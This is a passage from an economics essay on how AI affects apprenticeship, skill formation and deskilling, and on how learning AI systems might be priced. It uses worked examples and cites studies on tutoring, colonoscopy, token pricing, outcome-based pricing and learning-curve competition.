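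A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. An apprentice can leave at any time with whatever she has learned, so the firm hands over its knowledge slowly enough that finishing is always worth more to her than leaving. Suppose she works unpaid for T years, then keeps everything she produces, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The firm's profit from her, in today's money, is

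profit = T × X × e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of free work, but the firm has to start the apprentice with less knowledge, so she produces less in each of those years. Profit is highest when the apprenticeship lasts 1/r years, where r is the discount rate, or ten years at a rate of 10%. She then starts out producing 1/e, or about 37%, of what an expert produces. If AI can do less than that, it doesn't affect the apprenticeship, because the firm would have taught her that much on the first day anyway. If AI can do more, the firm has to start her at a higher level, which leaves less knowledge for her to work for and makes the apprenticeship shorter.

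| Expert's yearly output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of apprenticeship | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 5.0 | 10 years | $1.84 million |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | 1.7 | 5.1 years | $1.53 million |
| $500,000 | $450,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $0.47 million |
| $1,000,000 | $300,000 | 3.3 | 10 years | $3.68 million |

The firm must pay for recruiting and teaching out of this profit. If that costs $1 million, the firm still takes apprentices in the second row, where the ratio is well below e, but not in the third. In the last row, AI has doubled what an expert can produce, and the apprenticeship is worth more than ever.

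A human-level learner would keep raising *a* as it gained experience. Once the machine was as good as the expert, the ratio would be 1 and the firm would have nothing left to sell to an apprentice. The bargain would survive only where a trained person working with the machine produced much more than the machine alone.

### Who learns from whom

Apprenticeship can deteriorate even if firms hire as many juniors as before. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that novices pick up tacit knowledge by working next to an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Applicants can't accept a wage below zero, and they can't borrow to pay for a place because a lender can't repossess what they learn.

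Suppose a top expert with a skill of 100 teaches six novices, and ordinary experts with a skill of 60 teach another six. If each novice becomes as skilled as their teacher, the next generation's average skill is 80. If machines take over half of the routine work, the top expert needs only three novices, and the other three go to ordinary experts. Everyone still has a job and output rises at once, but the next generation's average skill falls to 70. If automation instead saves the top expert enough time to run three times as many projects, she needs nine novices, and the average rises to 90.

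Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence is thin. It includes weaker employment among young workers in exposed occupations, though the cause of that weakness is still disputed. It also includes anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

A firm that automates its beginners' tasks also harms other firms, which would have hired some of those beginners later. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn from the tasks that machines don't do and later become managers, who create new tasks. If learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can end up in either of two long-run states. In one, cheaper technology helps managers create more work for beginners to learn from. In the other, which the paper calls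 a "human-capital trap", cheaper technology takes over beginners' work until nobody learns anything. Profits are about the same in both states, so firms have little reason to get out of the trap, and workers bear nearly all of the loss.

This result depends on managers creating tasks for people to do. If machines could learn those tasks too, the better of the two states would be harder to sustain. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) also model junior work as preparation for senior work, and conclude that automating junior work can disrupt the build-up of skill that later output depends on.

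### Whether a skill lasts long enough to pay

Someone deciding whether to take a course can treat the arrival of a machine as a yearly risk. Suppose a skill adds b dollars a year to her pay over a career of N years, she discounts future money at a rate r, and each year there is a chance h that a machine makes the skill worthless. The skill's present value, meaning what all that extra pay is worth to her today, is

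V = b × (1 − e^(−(r + h)N)) / (r + h)

The risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The table uses $10,000 a year, 40 years, a 5% discount rate and a course that costs $60,000, including the wages she gives up while studying.

| Yearly chance that the skill becomes worthless | Present value | Gain or loss after paying for the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $173,000 | +$113,000 |
| 10% | $66,500 | +$6,500 |
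| 20% | $40,000 | −$20,000 |

The course stops paying for itself when the risk of the skill losing its value reaches about 11.6% a year. With the rising hazard rates in the earlier illustration of Sutskever's forecast, the skill would be worth about $76,000 if it lost all its value on the day a human-level learner arrived. Its value would probably last longer, because deployment takes time. On those odds, the course is worth taking, but only by a small margin.

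A durable skill can be a better investment even if it pays less. A skill that adds $7,000 a year, with a 5% yearly risk of becoming obsolete, is worth about $68,700, slightly more than one that adds $10,000 a year with a 10% risk.

Long courses lose the most value when the risk is low now and rises later. Suppose an occupation faces no risk for five years and a 20% risk each year after that. Someone who takes a one-year course can work for four of the safe years, compared with only one for someone who takes a four-year course. The short course costs $25,000 and adds $10,000 to annual earnings, while the long one costs $100,000 and adds $20,000. Students pay at the start, and all amounts are in today's money.

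| Course | Net gain with no risk | Net gain if the risk begins after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $138,000 | $41,000 |
| Four years | $173,000 | −$22,000 |

The short course also has option value, because its graduate can decide next year whether to study more. But medical training can't be split into one-year courses, so students, like employers, have the most reason to hold back from training for occupations that take a long time to learn. The calculation doesn't include the higher pay that the few who did train would earn from their scarcity if the machines arrived late.

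### Learning with AI at hand

People in training have to decide how much to let AI do for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers spend up to 35 minutes on two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the programmers who had the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who didn't scored 67%.

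The group with AI wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used AI seems to have mattered a lot. The four who had AI do all the coding finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use AI, so the stronger learners may have asked better questions.

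The study was a single session of about an hour, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user. Their early trials also suggest that keeping AI out of training is hard. In two of them, between a quarter and a third of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

Larger trials with simpler tasks found an effect in the same direction. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could stay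 in by asking the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. This is probably the better estimate.

People who had mainly asked for answers accounted for most of the loss. They got 65% right in the final test, while people who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants' pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. A junior lawyer who wants to become a partner has more reason to persist, but she also has more deadlines.

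AI can also teach well. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. After tutoring by a Google model, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% after tutoring by people alone. Expert tutors checked every message from the model and could rewrite it, so the trial doesn't show how well the model teaches unsupervised. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors that taught students directly for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Students learned as much from AI as from one-to-one video calls with human tutors.

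These results are compatible with the losses in the other experiments, because a tutor makes the student do the work. *AI Cosmos* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly, with 54 people learning to program. Some used an ordinary chatbot, others used one that refused to give complete solutions, and the rest used the restricted chatbot along with a workbench for writing and running code. The group with the workbench learned the most, so having a chance to practise seems to matter as well as withholding complete solutions.

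All of this evidence covers minutes or months, but a claims handler or a lawyer learns over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that most of the datasets with millions of observations don't record whether anyone learned, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

### Whether experts lose what they know

Doctors provide the best evidence on skills that people already have. A colonoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study covered 1,443 examinations but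 wasn't randomized, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

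| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI but didn't clearly learn anything from it. The trial could have missed a moderate gain or loss, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

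Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who rely on AI may be less attentive on days they work without it, but may become attentive again once they stop using it altogether. If so, they would keep their underlying skill but might still perform worse when a hospital's AI occasionally fails.

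### Teaching the machine

Employees already spend part of their time training machines. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. They described learning new skills from AI while writing down their own tacit knowledge as instructions and standards for it to follow. About 12% described new kinds of work centered on directing AI agents.

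Writing such instructions is slow. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) studied developers as they wrote files that tell coding agents how to work, and even experienced developers struggled to write good files without guidance. One had to go back mid-task to add a forgotten requirement. Ready-made files from the internet didn't help much, because they go out of date and rarely contain a particular company's conventions.

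In Becker's terms this is firm-specific training, but the machine can't leave for another employer, so the firm can pay the whole cost and expect the whole return. If an employee spends three hours a week correcting and documenting, at $30 an hour, that time costs the firm about $4,500 a year. The firm can then give the results to every copy of the system.

The employee is in a weaker position. Becker argued that people have an incentive to invest in skills because "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it". He contrasted skills with unpatented inventions, which anybody can copy. Once a machine has learned a skill from an employee, her skill is more like an unpatented invention, because her employer can keep using it after she leaves.

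Under American and English law, an employer generally owns the documents that an employee writes as part of her job, while she can take her general skill and experience elsewhere. A file of instructions for an AI turns some of that experience into a document. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) observes that the organization, rather than the worker, controls the systems that store what workplace assistants retain. It gives the example of an assistant that was trained on the conversations of successful customer-support workers and introduced to more than 5,000 staff, so that the successful workers in effect trained their colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

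Workers who expect their employer to use their contributions against them tend to withhold what they know, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI*. They may have good reason to. Suppose a claims handler earns an extra $8,000 a year because she can spot fraud that others miss. Over ten years, discounted at 5%, that is worth about $63,000, and she could lose all of it if a machine learns the skill from her. If the skill saved only $200 a year per handler, an insurer with 1,000 handlers would gain $200,000 a year, so it could pay her more than $63,000 and still make a large profit.

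That bargain is hard to strike. She can't prove the trick is valuable without revealing it. If ten of her colleagues also know it, the insurer needs only one of them to teach the machine, and the others lose their extra pay and get nothing in return. Unless they negotiate together, each has a reason to sell first and cheaply. The machine may also learn the trick from records of her decisions, in which case refusing to explain it would only delay the loss.

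### What firms, schools and governments could do

Changing how trainees use AI is the easiest response for firms. They could give beginners an assistant that offers hints but withholds answers. This has the best experimental support of any response, although the trials covered school mathematics, programming exercises and exam preparation rather than years at a job. However, a trainee who does by hand what AI could do in seconds produces less, and the firm will want someone to pay for the lost output.

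Firms could also rebuild junior jobs around checking AI's work. For call centres, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests a career that starts with answering calls, moves on to cases AI can't settle, then to judging and designing AI's conversations, and ends with supervising operations. It isn't clear whether firms will invest in such careers. The debugging results are a reason for caution, because people who learned with AI were worst at finding errors, which is the skill this career requires.

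Rayo suggests that trainees could repay their employer by accepting lower pay for some time after training. This would replace the income the firm used to get from routine work, but a machine may learn the skill before the trainee has finished paying for it.

Schools could do more of the early training themselves, so that new employees are better than AI on their first day. Rayo recommends teaching principles that apply across many kinds of work, which should also take longer to become obsolete. Nobody has shown that schools can do this fast enough to stay ahead of AI. AI tutoring could help by making courses cheaper. If it cut the cost of the $60,000 course to $30,000, the course would pay off even with a 20% yearly risk of obsolescence.

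Exams without AI would give students a reason to practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. These contests may select people who use AI to practise more rather than less. Because the study is observational, it can't show that adding exams without AI would change how anyone studies.

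Governments could subsidize apprenticeships with grants or loans, as some already do. A loan that graduates repay only while their earnings are high would suit the problem best, because the government would carry the risk that a skill becomes obsolete. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits that firms make from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate. They warn against taxing the technology as a whole, since it also helps managers create work that people can learn from. Tax offices would have to distinguish between the two uses, which would be hard when one AI system does both.

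Governments have responded to AI with more modest programmes. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, mentions free AI training in Britain and training credits in some American states. It notes that such programmes teach people to use AI rather than the craft that juniors used to learn from routine work. These courses can't replace years of paid practice under someone who is good at the job.

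## How learning systems would be priced

A seller can't keep charging less for a job than it costs to do, and a buyer won't pay more than its next-best option costs. Suppose an AI claims handler uses $4 of computing per claim and the seller pays people $6 per claim to check its work, so the seller must charge at least $10 per claim. If a human handler spends an hour on the claim and costs the insurer $30, the insurer will pay at most $30 for the AI to handle it. The same comparison caps the human handler's wages.

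Mistakes reduce what the insurer will pay. If the machine's errors cost $5 a claim more than the handler's would, the most it will pay is $25 a claim. That falls to $14 if a rival sells an equally good system at that price.

A worker's cost limits the price of a system only if the system can do the whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. So buyers mostly compare today's agents with each other, or with an employee who uses a cheaper tool.

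### Competition and scarce chips

A single seller could charge close to $25 a claim. If two sellers have equally good systems and spare capacity, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price is near $10. Sutskever told Patel that he expects something like this to happen with systems that learn as people do. In the past, he said, when one company produced an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar and began to "push the prices down".

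Rival labs' prices already move together. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 for input and $40 for output. This pattern could come from competition or from two sellers copying each other's price lists. We would need to know how close the prices are to cost to tell which, and the labs don't publish what a token costs them.

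A price of $10 a claim also wouldn't cover any of the cost of developing the system. If development cost $1 billion and the seller expected to handle 100 million claims, it would have to charge another $10 per claim to recover that cost.

A shortage of chips can keep the price up even with many sellers. Suppose all of a seller's chips are busy, and a drug company would pay $12 for the computing needed to process one claim. Serving the insurer now costs the seller $12 in lost sales instead of $4 in running costs, so the lower limit rises from $10 to $18. Rivals can't undercut that price if their chips are busy too. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

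A seller could charge less during its quiet hours, as some electricity companies do. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) surveyed AI sellers' public price pages in September 2026 and found one seller that did this, the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

### How fast costs are falling

The lower limit on the price of any fixed level of ability has been falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

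Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. If human-level learners followed this pattern, the first would be expensive only briefly. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that labs have been using investors' money to sell at a loss. Their costs may therefore have fallen more slowly than their prices.

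The latest releases fit the trend. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, a model about eleven weeks older, at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). As a coding agent, however, it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, the model it replaced.

Estimates of the price decline across the whole market are much lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, but didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each point in time and count how many tokens it needs, while Zhu includes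 more expensive models and counts only the price per token.

Customers that stayed with the same model got a price cut of only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for a similar price, so customers had to switch to benefit. Switching is easy for an insurer that uses a general-purpose model, but much harder for one that has spent a year teaching a system its business. Unless the seller can transfer what the system has learned to each new model, that insurer's costs may fall by closer to 7% a year than 13-fold.

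### Why a finished job gets cheaper more slowly

Computing is only part of the cost of a finished job. In the claims example, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing cuts that part of the cost from $4 to 31 cents, but the seller still pays $6 for checking. The total falls 37%, from $10 to $6.31. Another 13-fold fall the next year saves only 28 cents more. After that, the seller can cut costs much further only if the system learns to work with less checking.

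The number of tokens per job also changes. If the agent starts reading the customer's whole history before handling each claim and uses ten times as many tokens, the 31 cents becomes $3.08 and most of the saving disappears. The insurer might still prefer this if the extra reading prevents expensive mistakes.

The table gives the price per token and the average cost per test task for four OpenAI models. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) and *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

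| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 |

GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used fewer of them, so a task cost about 1.6 times as much. On coding tasks, it used a third as many tokens and cost about the same. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same main prices as its predecessor and produced 10% to 30% more tokens, yet it cost 31% less per task. This was probably partly because OpenAI had halved its charge for rereading material the model had already processed, which agents do constantly.

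OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Whether this makes a task cheaper depends on how much thinking the user requests. Willison has every new model draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the "high" setting, the drawing cost 18 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 12 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the maximum setting, the cost rose from 63 cents to 89 cents, even though each token was 20% cheaper. These are single drawings, so they only illustrate the effect.

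Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the market, but couldn't establish whether it had fallen after adjusting for ability. This was mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Nobody has a good data series for the cost of a finished, usable piece of work, which is what buyers most want to know.

Total spending can rise while any fixed task gets cheaper, because users move on to bigger models and harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running the best models of the day rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models keep getting bigger and doing more reasoning. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes training and research as well as serving customers.

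### Four ways to charge

Sellers can charge for tokens, for each person who uses the product (a "seat"), for each finished result, or by the month for an agent's time. The choice determines who pays when a job turns out to be harder than expected.

| Charge | If the job needs extra computing | If the work is no good | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Customer pays more | Customer has paid anyway | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 per million tokens in and $10 out |
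| Per seat | Seller absorbs it, up to any usage limit | Customer has paid anyway | Microsoft office plans with Copilot, $18 to $32 a month |
| Per finished result | Seller absorbs it | Seller earns nothing | Intercom's Fin, $0.99 per resolved conversation |
| Per agent-month | Customer gets less work for the month's fee | Customer has paid anyway | None in Gupta's survey |

Gupta examined 52 products from AI companies and found that 23 had no public price. Of the rest, 55% were subscriptions with a usage limit. Limits matter because a few heavy users can make a flat fee unprofitable. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions in 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

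Sellers also combine pricing methods. Microsoft requires a paid seat for Copilot Cowork, an agent that writes documents and builds spreadsheets, and bills each task by the computing it uses, according to Digi.no's *Microsoft tar løpende betalt for bruk av sin nye KI-agent*. Employers can set a cap for each employee or team. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, began billing for most of its new usage meters on December 3, 2026. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* that the number of employees no longer indicates how much work a company puts through its software.

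Sellers rarely charge for results, although that seems an obvious way to price a digital worker. Only one of the 52 products in Gupta's main sample was priced this way, and it was in customer service, as were three others he studied separately. Resolved customer queries are fairly easy to count, whereas a buyer and seller could argue for months about whether a marketing plan had worked. Even the count of resolved queries can be disputed, because a customer who gives up may look the same in the records as one who got an answer.

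This pricing method is starting to spread to other routine work. UiPath will charge per document for agents that check orders, prices and approvals (Dina, 2026, *UiPath will charge per document for its new finance AI agents*). The company's pitch is "Your accounts payable is not special". A standard price suits standard work but would be harder to set for a job that differs a lot between firms.

A seller that charges for results has to cover the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs 20 cents and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs 20 / 0.6 = 33 cents, and a price of $0.99 is very profitable. At a 20% success rate, each success costs $1 and the seller loses money. Sellers often limit this risk with a minimum bill. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution for at least 50 resolutions a month. Unless' *Flex plan* charges €0.99 with a minimum of 100, so a customer pays at least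 €99 a month even if the agent resolves nothing.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use on coding tasks varied widely and was hard to predict, and concluded that charging by consumption would probably remain the most practical option for now. But a seller with 100,000 jobs can average out much of this variation, unlike a small customer with one big job. The harder problem for the seller is that a fixed price attracts the customers with the hardest jobs.

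*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging per token rewards sellers for long-winded answers, while subscriptions reward them for lowering quality to save money. Payment for results avoids both problems, but if a few sellers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power may be able to get it.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models how the gains from AI are divided. In its example, an employee earns $2,400 a week supervising a coding agent. When payment depends on results, the AI provider gets 20% of the value of successful fixes and the employee gets 10% as a bonus. If the week's fixes are worth $5,000, the provider earns $1,000, the employee $2,900 and the firm $1,100. In a week with no successful fixes, the firm loses the salary but pays nothing for the AI, whereas under token pricing it would also owe the token bill.

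### What changes when the product learns

How the seller charges also determines who benefits when the system improves. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle 1,000 claims a month, and practice halves the tokens the agent needs for each. If the insurer pays per token, its bill and the seller's revenue both fall by half. If it pays $12 per claim, its bill stays at $12,000 and the seller keeps the saving. If it pays $12,000 a month for the agent's time, and the agent can now handle 2,000 claims, the insurer's cost per claim falls from $12 to $6.

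Fin's price suggests that sellers paid by results don't automatically pass on savings from cheaper computing. The price was $0.99 at launch in March 2023 and was still $0.99 in September 2026, while the cost of a given benchmark score fell enormously. Fin may well use more computing now and answer harder questions, so the unchanged price doesn't show how much of the saving the seller kept.

An experienced instance could also cost more than a novice. If a human handler costs an insurer $5,000 a month, a novice instance that does 0.4 of her work is worth at most $2,000 a month, and an experienced one that does 1.2 times her work is worth $6,000. Both instances use about the same amount of computing. Experienced people can charge more because there are few of them, but a seller can copy an experienced instance as easily as a new one. The premium for experience would last only until rival sellers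 had equally experienced systems. Competition should then push the prices of novice and experienced instances towards the same running cost.

No other seller can offer the same knowledge of a particular insurer's rules, garages and customers, so the insurer and the seller have to bargain over what that knowledge is worth. The insurer has a good argument that it has already paid for it, since its staff spent hours correcting the system. If the seller raised the fee as the system improved, it would be charging the insurer for what the insurer's own staff had taught the system.

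The insurer has a stronger claim to credit if what the system learns from it also helps the seller's other customers. The insurer could ask for a discount, a share of later revenue, or a promise that its rivals won't get the benefit. But it can't charge much for a lesson the seller could get from fifty other insurers.

### Charging less in order to learn

A seller can work out how large a discount the lessons justify. In *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981), the economist Michael Spence analysed firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. Such a firm should subtract the value of what it will save later from what a job costs today:

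effective cost = c − β × d × N

Here c is today's cost, d is how much one job reduces the cost of each job next period, N is the number of jobs the firm expects to do then, and β is what a dollar next period is worth today.

Suppose an insurance claim costs $10 to process, and learning from it cuts the seller's cost next period by a tenth of a cent on each of 3,000 jobs. That saves $3, which is worth $2.70 today if the discount factor β is 0.9. The seller should therefore price as if the claim cost $7.30. The $2.70 is also the most the seller would pay for permission to learn from the claim. An insurer that doesn't let the seller learn from its data should expect a price based on the full $10.

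If the seller charges $7.30 each for 3,000 claims that cost $10 each to handle, it loses $8,100 in the first period. In the next period, each claim costs only $7 to handle, so the seller saves $9,000, which is worth $8,100 today, the same as the loss. It recovers the loss only if it can then charge $10. Rivals that learned as much from their own customers could force the price down towards $7, and then the insurers would get the savings.

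Spence showed that a firm that valued future dollars as much as present ones would price as if it had already reached its final cost. In the example, setting β to 1 gives an effective cost of $7, the same as next period's cost. Prices can therefore start low and fall much less than costs do.

The discount depends heavily on how many later jobs will benefit.

| Jobs expected next period | Value today of one job's lesson | Effective cost |
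|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.90 | $9.10 |
| 3,000 | $2.70 | $7.30 |
| 10,000 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| 12,000 | $10.80 | −$0.80 |

In the last row, the seller would pay customers up to 80 cents to send it a claim. What a human handler learns from a claim improves only the few hundred claims she will see that year, but a developer that could merge lessons could apply the same lesson to every claim that any copy handles. Human-level learners might therefore be very cheap at first, or even free, in fields where the seller expected to grow quickly. The discount would shrink as the easy lessons ran out, because what the system learned from each new job would then save less.

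### When a low price becomes predatory

A price is predatory if it makes sense only because it could drive a rival out of the market. By this test, charging $7.30 for a job that costs $10 is not predatory, because what the system learns from the job is worth the loss even if every rival survives. At $6, the seller gives up a further $1.30 per claim, or $3,900 on 3,000 claims. To recover that in the next period, it would have to charge about $1.44 more per claim than it otherwise could, which it might manage if a rival had left.

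The distinction is harder to apply when sellers compete for the same customers. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modelled two sellers competing for one buyer after another. Each sale lowers the winner's later costs and denies the loser that experience. A seller that gets ahead can gain more from the next sale than its rival would, so its lead can grow. If the rival might leave the market, the leader has a reason to cut its price further. A low price can therefore be both an investment in learning and an attempt to drive out a competitor.

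Courts judge low prices mostly by looking at costs. American law treats a price as predatory only if it is below some appropriate measure of the seller's cost and the seller has a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. European Union law presumes that a dominant firm is abusing its position if it prices below average variable cost, and regulators don't have to prove that it could recover the losses. If the whole $10 is variable cost, a dominant seller charging $7.30 could be found to have broken European law even though the price is sensible. But if courts accepted learning as a defence, sellers would have a reason to exaggerate how much they expect to learn. By forecasting 5,000 jobs next period instead of 3,000, the seller could justify a price of $5.50.

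Prices may also rise later even if no rival leaves the market, because switching is expensive once a system has learned the customer's business. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 claims a year and would have to spend $40,000 to teach a rival's system. Over a two-year contract, its current seller can charge up to $2 more per claim than the rival before switching would save the insurer money. The insurer can ask for a cap on later years' prices before it starts teaching the system. Sellers competing for new customers may also offer bigger initial discounts in anticipation of the later profit, so the insurer doesn't necessarily pay more overall.

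### Prices of other goods and services

The effect on the price of anything else depends on how much of its cost AI can reduce:

fall in price = share of cost affected × saving on that share × part of the saving passed on

Suppose claims handling accounts for 10% of the cost of car insurance, and a learning system cuts that cost by 60%. If insurers pass on the full saving, a $1,000 premium falls by 6%, to $940. Most of the premium pays for repairs and injuries, which cheaper claims handling does little to reduce. If work that AI can do makes up 80% of the cost of a bookkeeping service, the same 60% cut would lower the price by 48%.

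How much of the saving firms pass on to customers depends on competition. If one insurer gets the learner first, its rivals' costs haven't changed, so it can keep charging nearly $1,000 and keep nearly all of the $60 saving as profit. Once all the insurers have it, competition should bring premiums down. A monopolist would pass on less. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half the saving, which would make the premium $970.

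Some prices could rise. A household that saves on insurance, software and legal advice may spend the money on housing or childcare, whose supply AI can't expand as easily. Data centers also compete with other buyers for electricity and components such as computer memory. Whether prices rise or fall on average also depends on central banks, which can cut interest rates if inflation drops below their targets.

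Official statistics might miss much of the fall in software prices. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the prices of the same software products over time for its consumer price index, without adjusting for quality. Applied to AI models, that method misses about 86% of the price decline Zhu measured, because it doesn't count the gain when a better product arrives at the old price. The same problem would arise with a system that improves while the customer uses it, and there would be no new product to compare. If the system learned to do twice as much work for the same monthly fee, the index would record no change.

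## Which competitive advantages would last

Patel was unconvinced by Sutskever's prediction that rivals would push prices down. In the same interview, Patel argued that the first company with a human-level learner would by default keep all the gains, because its model would collect skills and knowledge wherever people used it. The company could have a different instance learn each job in the economy and combine what they learned before anyone else had started.

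This assumes that the company remains the only one with the method for long enough, that employers let the system into their workplaces, and that the company can merge what the instances learn. The number of occupations is not an obstacle, because the US government's detailed list has fewer than 900, and by the earlier estimate the largest lab could run well over a million instances.

Sutskever expects the companies that imitate the first learner to specialize. One company might be much better than the others at some complicated area of business, and another at litigation. Patel objected that a system able to learn anything doesn't need to specialize. Sutskever replied that the system could learn litigation, but its owner might not want to start, because another company would already have put a huge amount of computing and experience into getting good at it.

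That reply has a weakness, because repeating a rival's learning is expensive only if learning is slow, and they were discussing a system that learns quickly. Patel instead argued that firms would specialize only if several of them got the learner at about the same time, since a company that had it alone could learn every specialty first. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a "strong intuition" that things wouldn't go that way. The only reason he gave was that practice differs from theory.

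Patel doesn't expect one company to dominate the market either. A week later, he wrote that some lab would probably make partial progress on continual learning, that people could tell how the lab had built the feature by using it, and that other labs would soon copy it and improve it slightly. The outcome he described to Sutskever would require somebody to solve the whole problem suddenly.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agrees about the sudden case. He told Patel, in *How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". But he doesn't expect one model to do this in every field, country and type of business at once, just as no single database has replaced all the others. Microsoft rents out computing for many companies' models, so it would benefit if he is right.

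### Learning from all customers and from one

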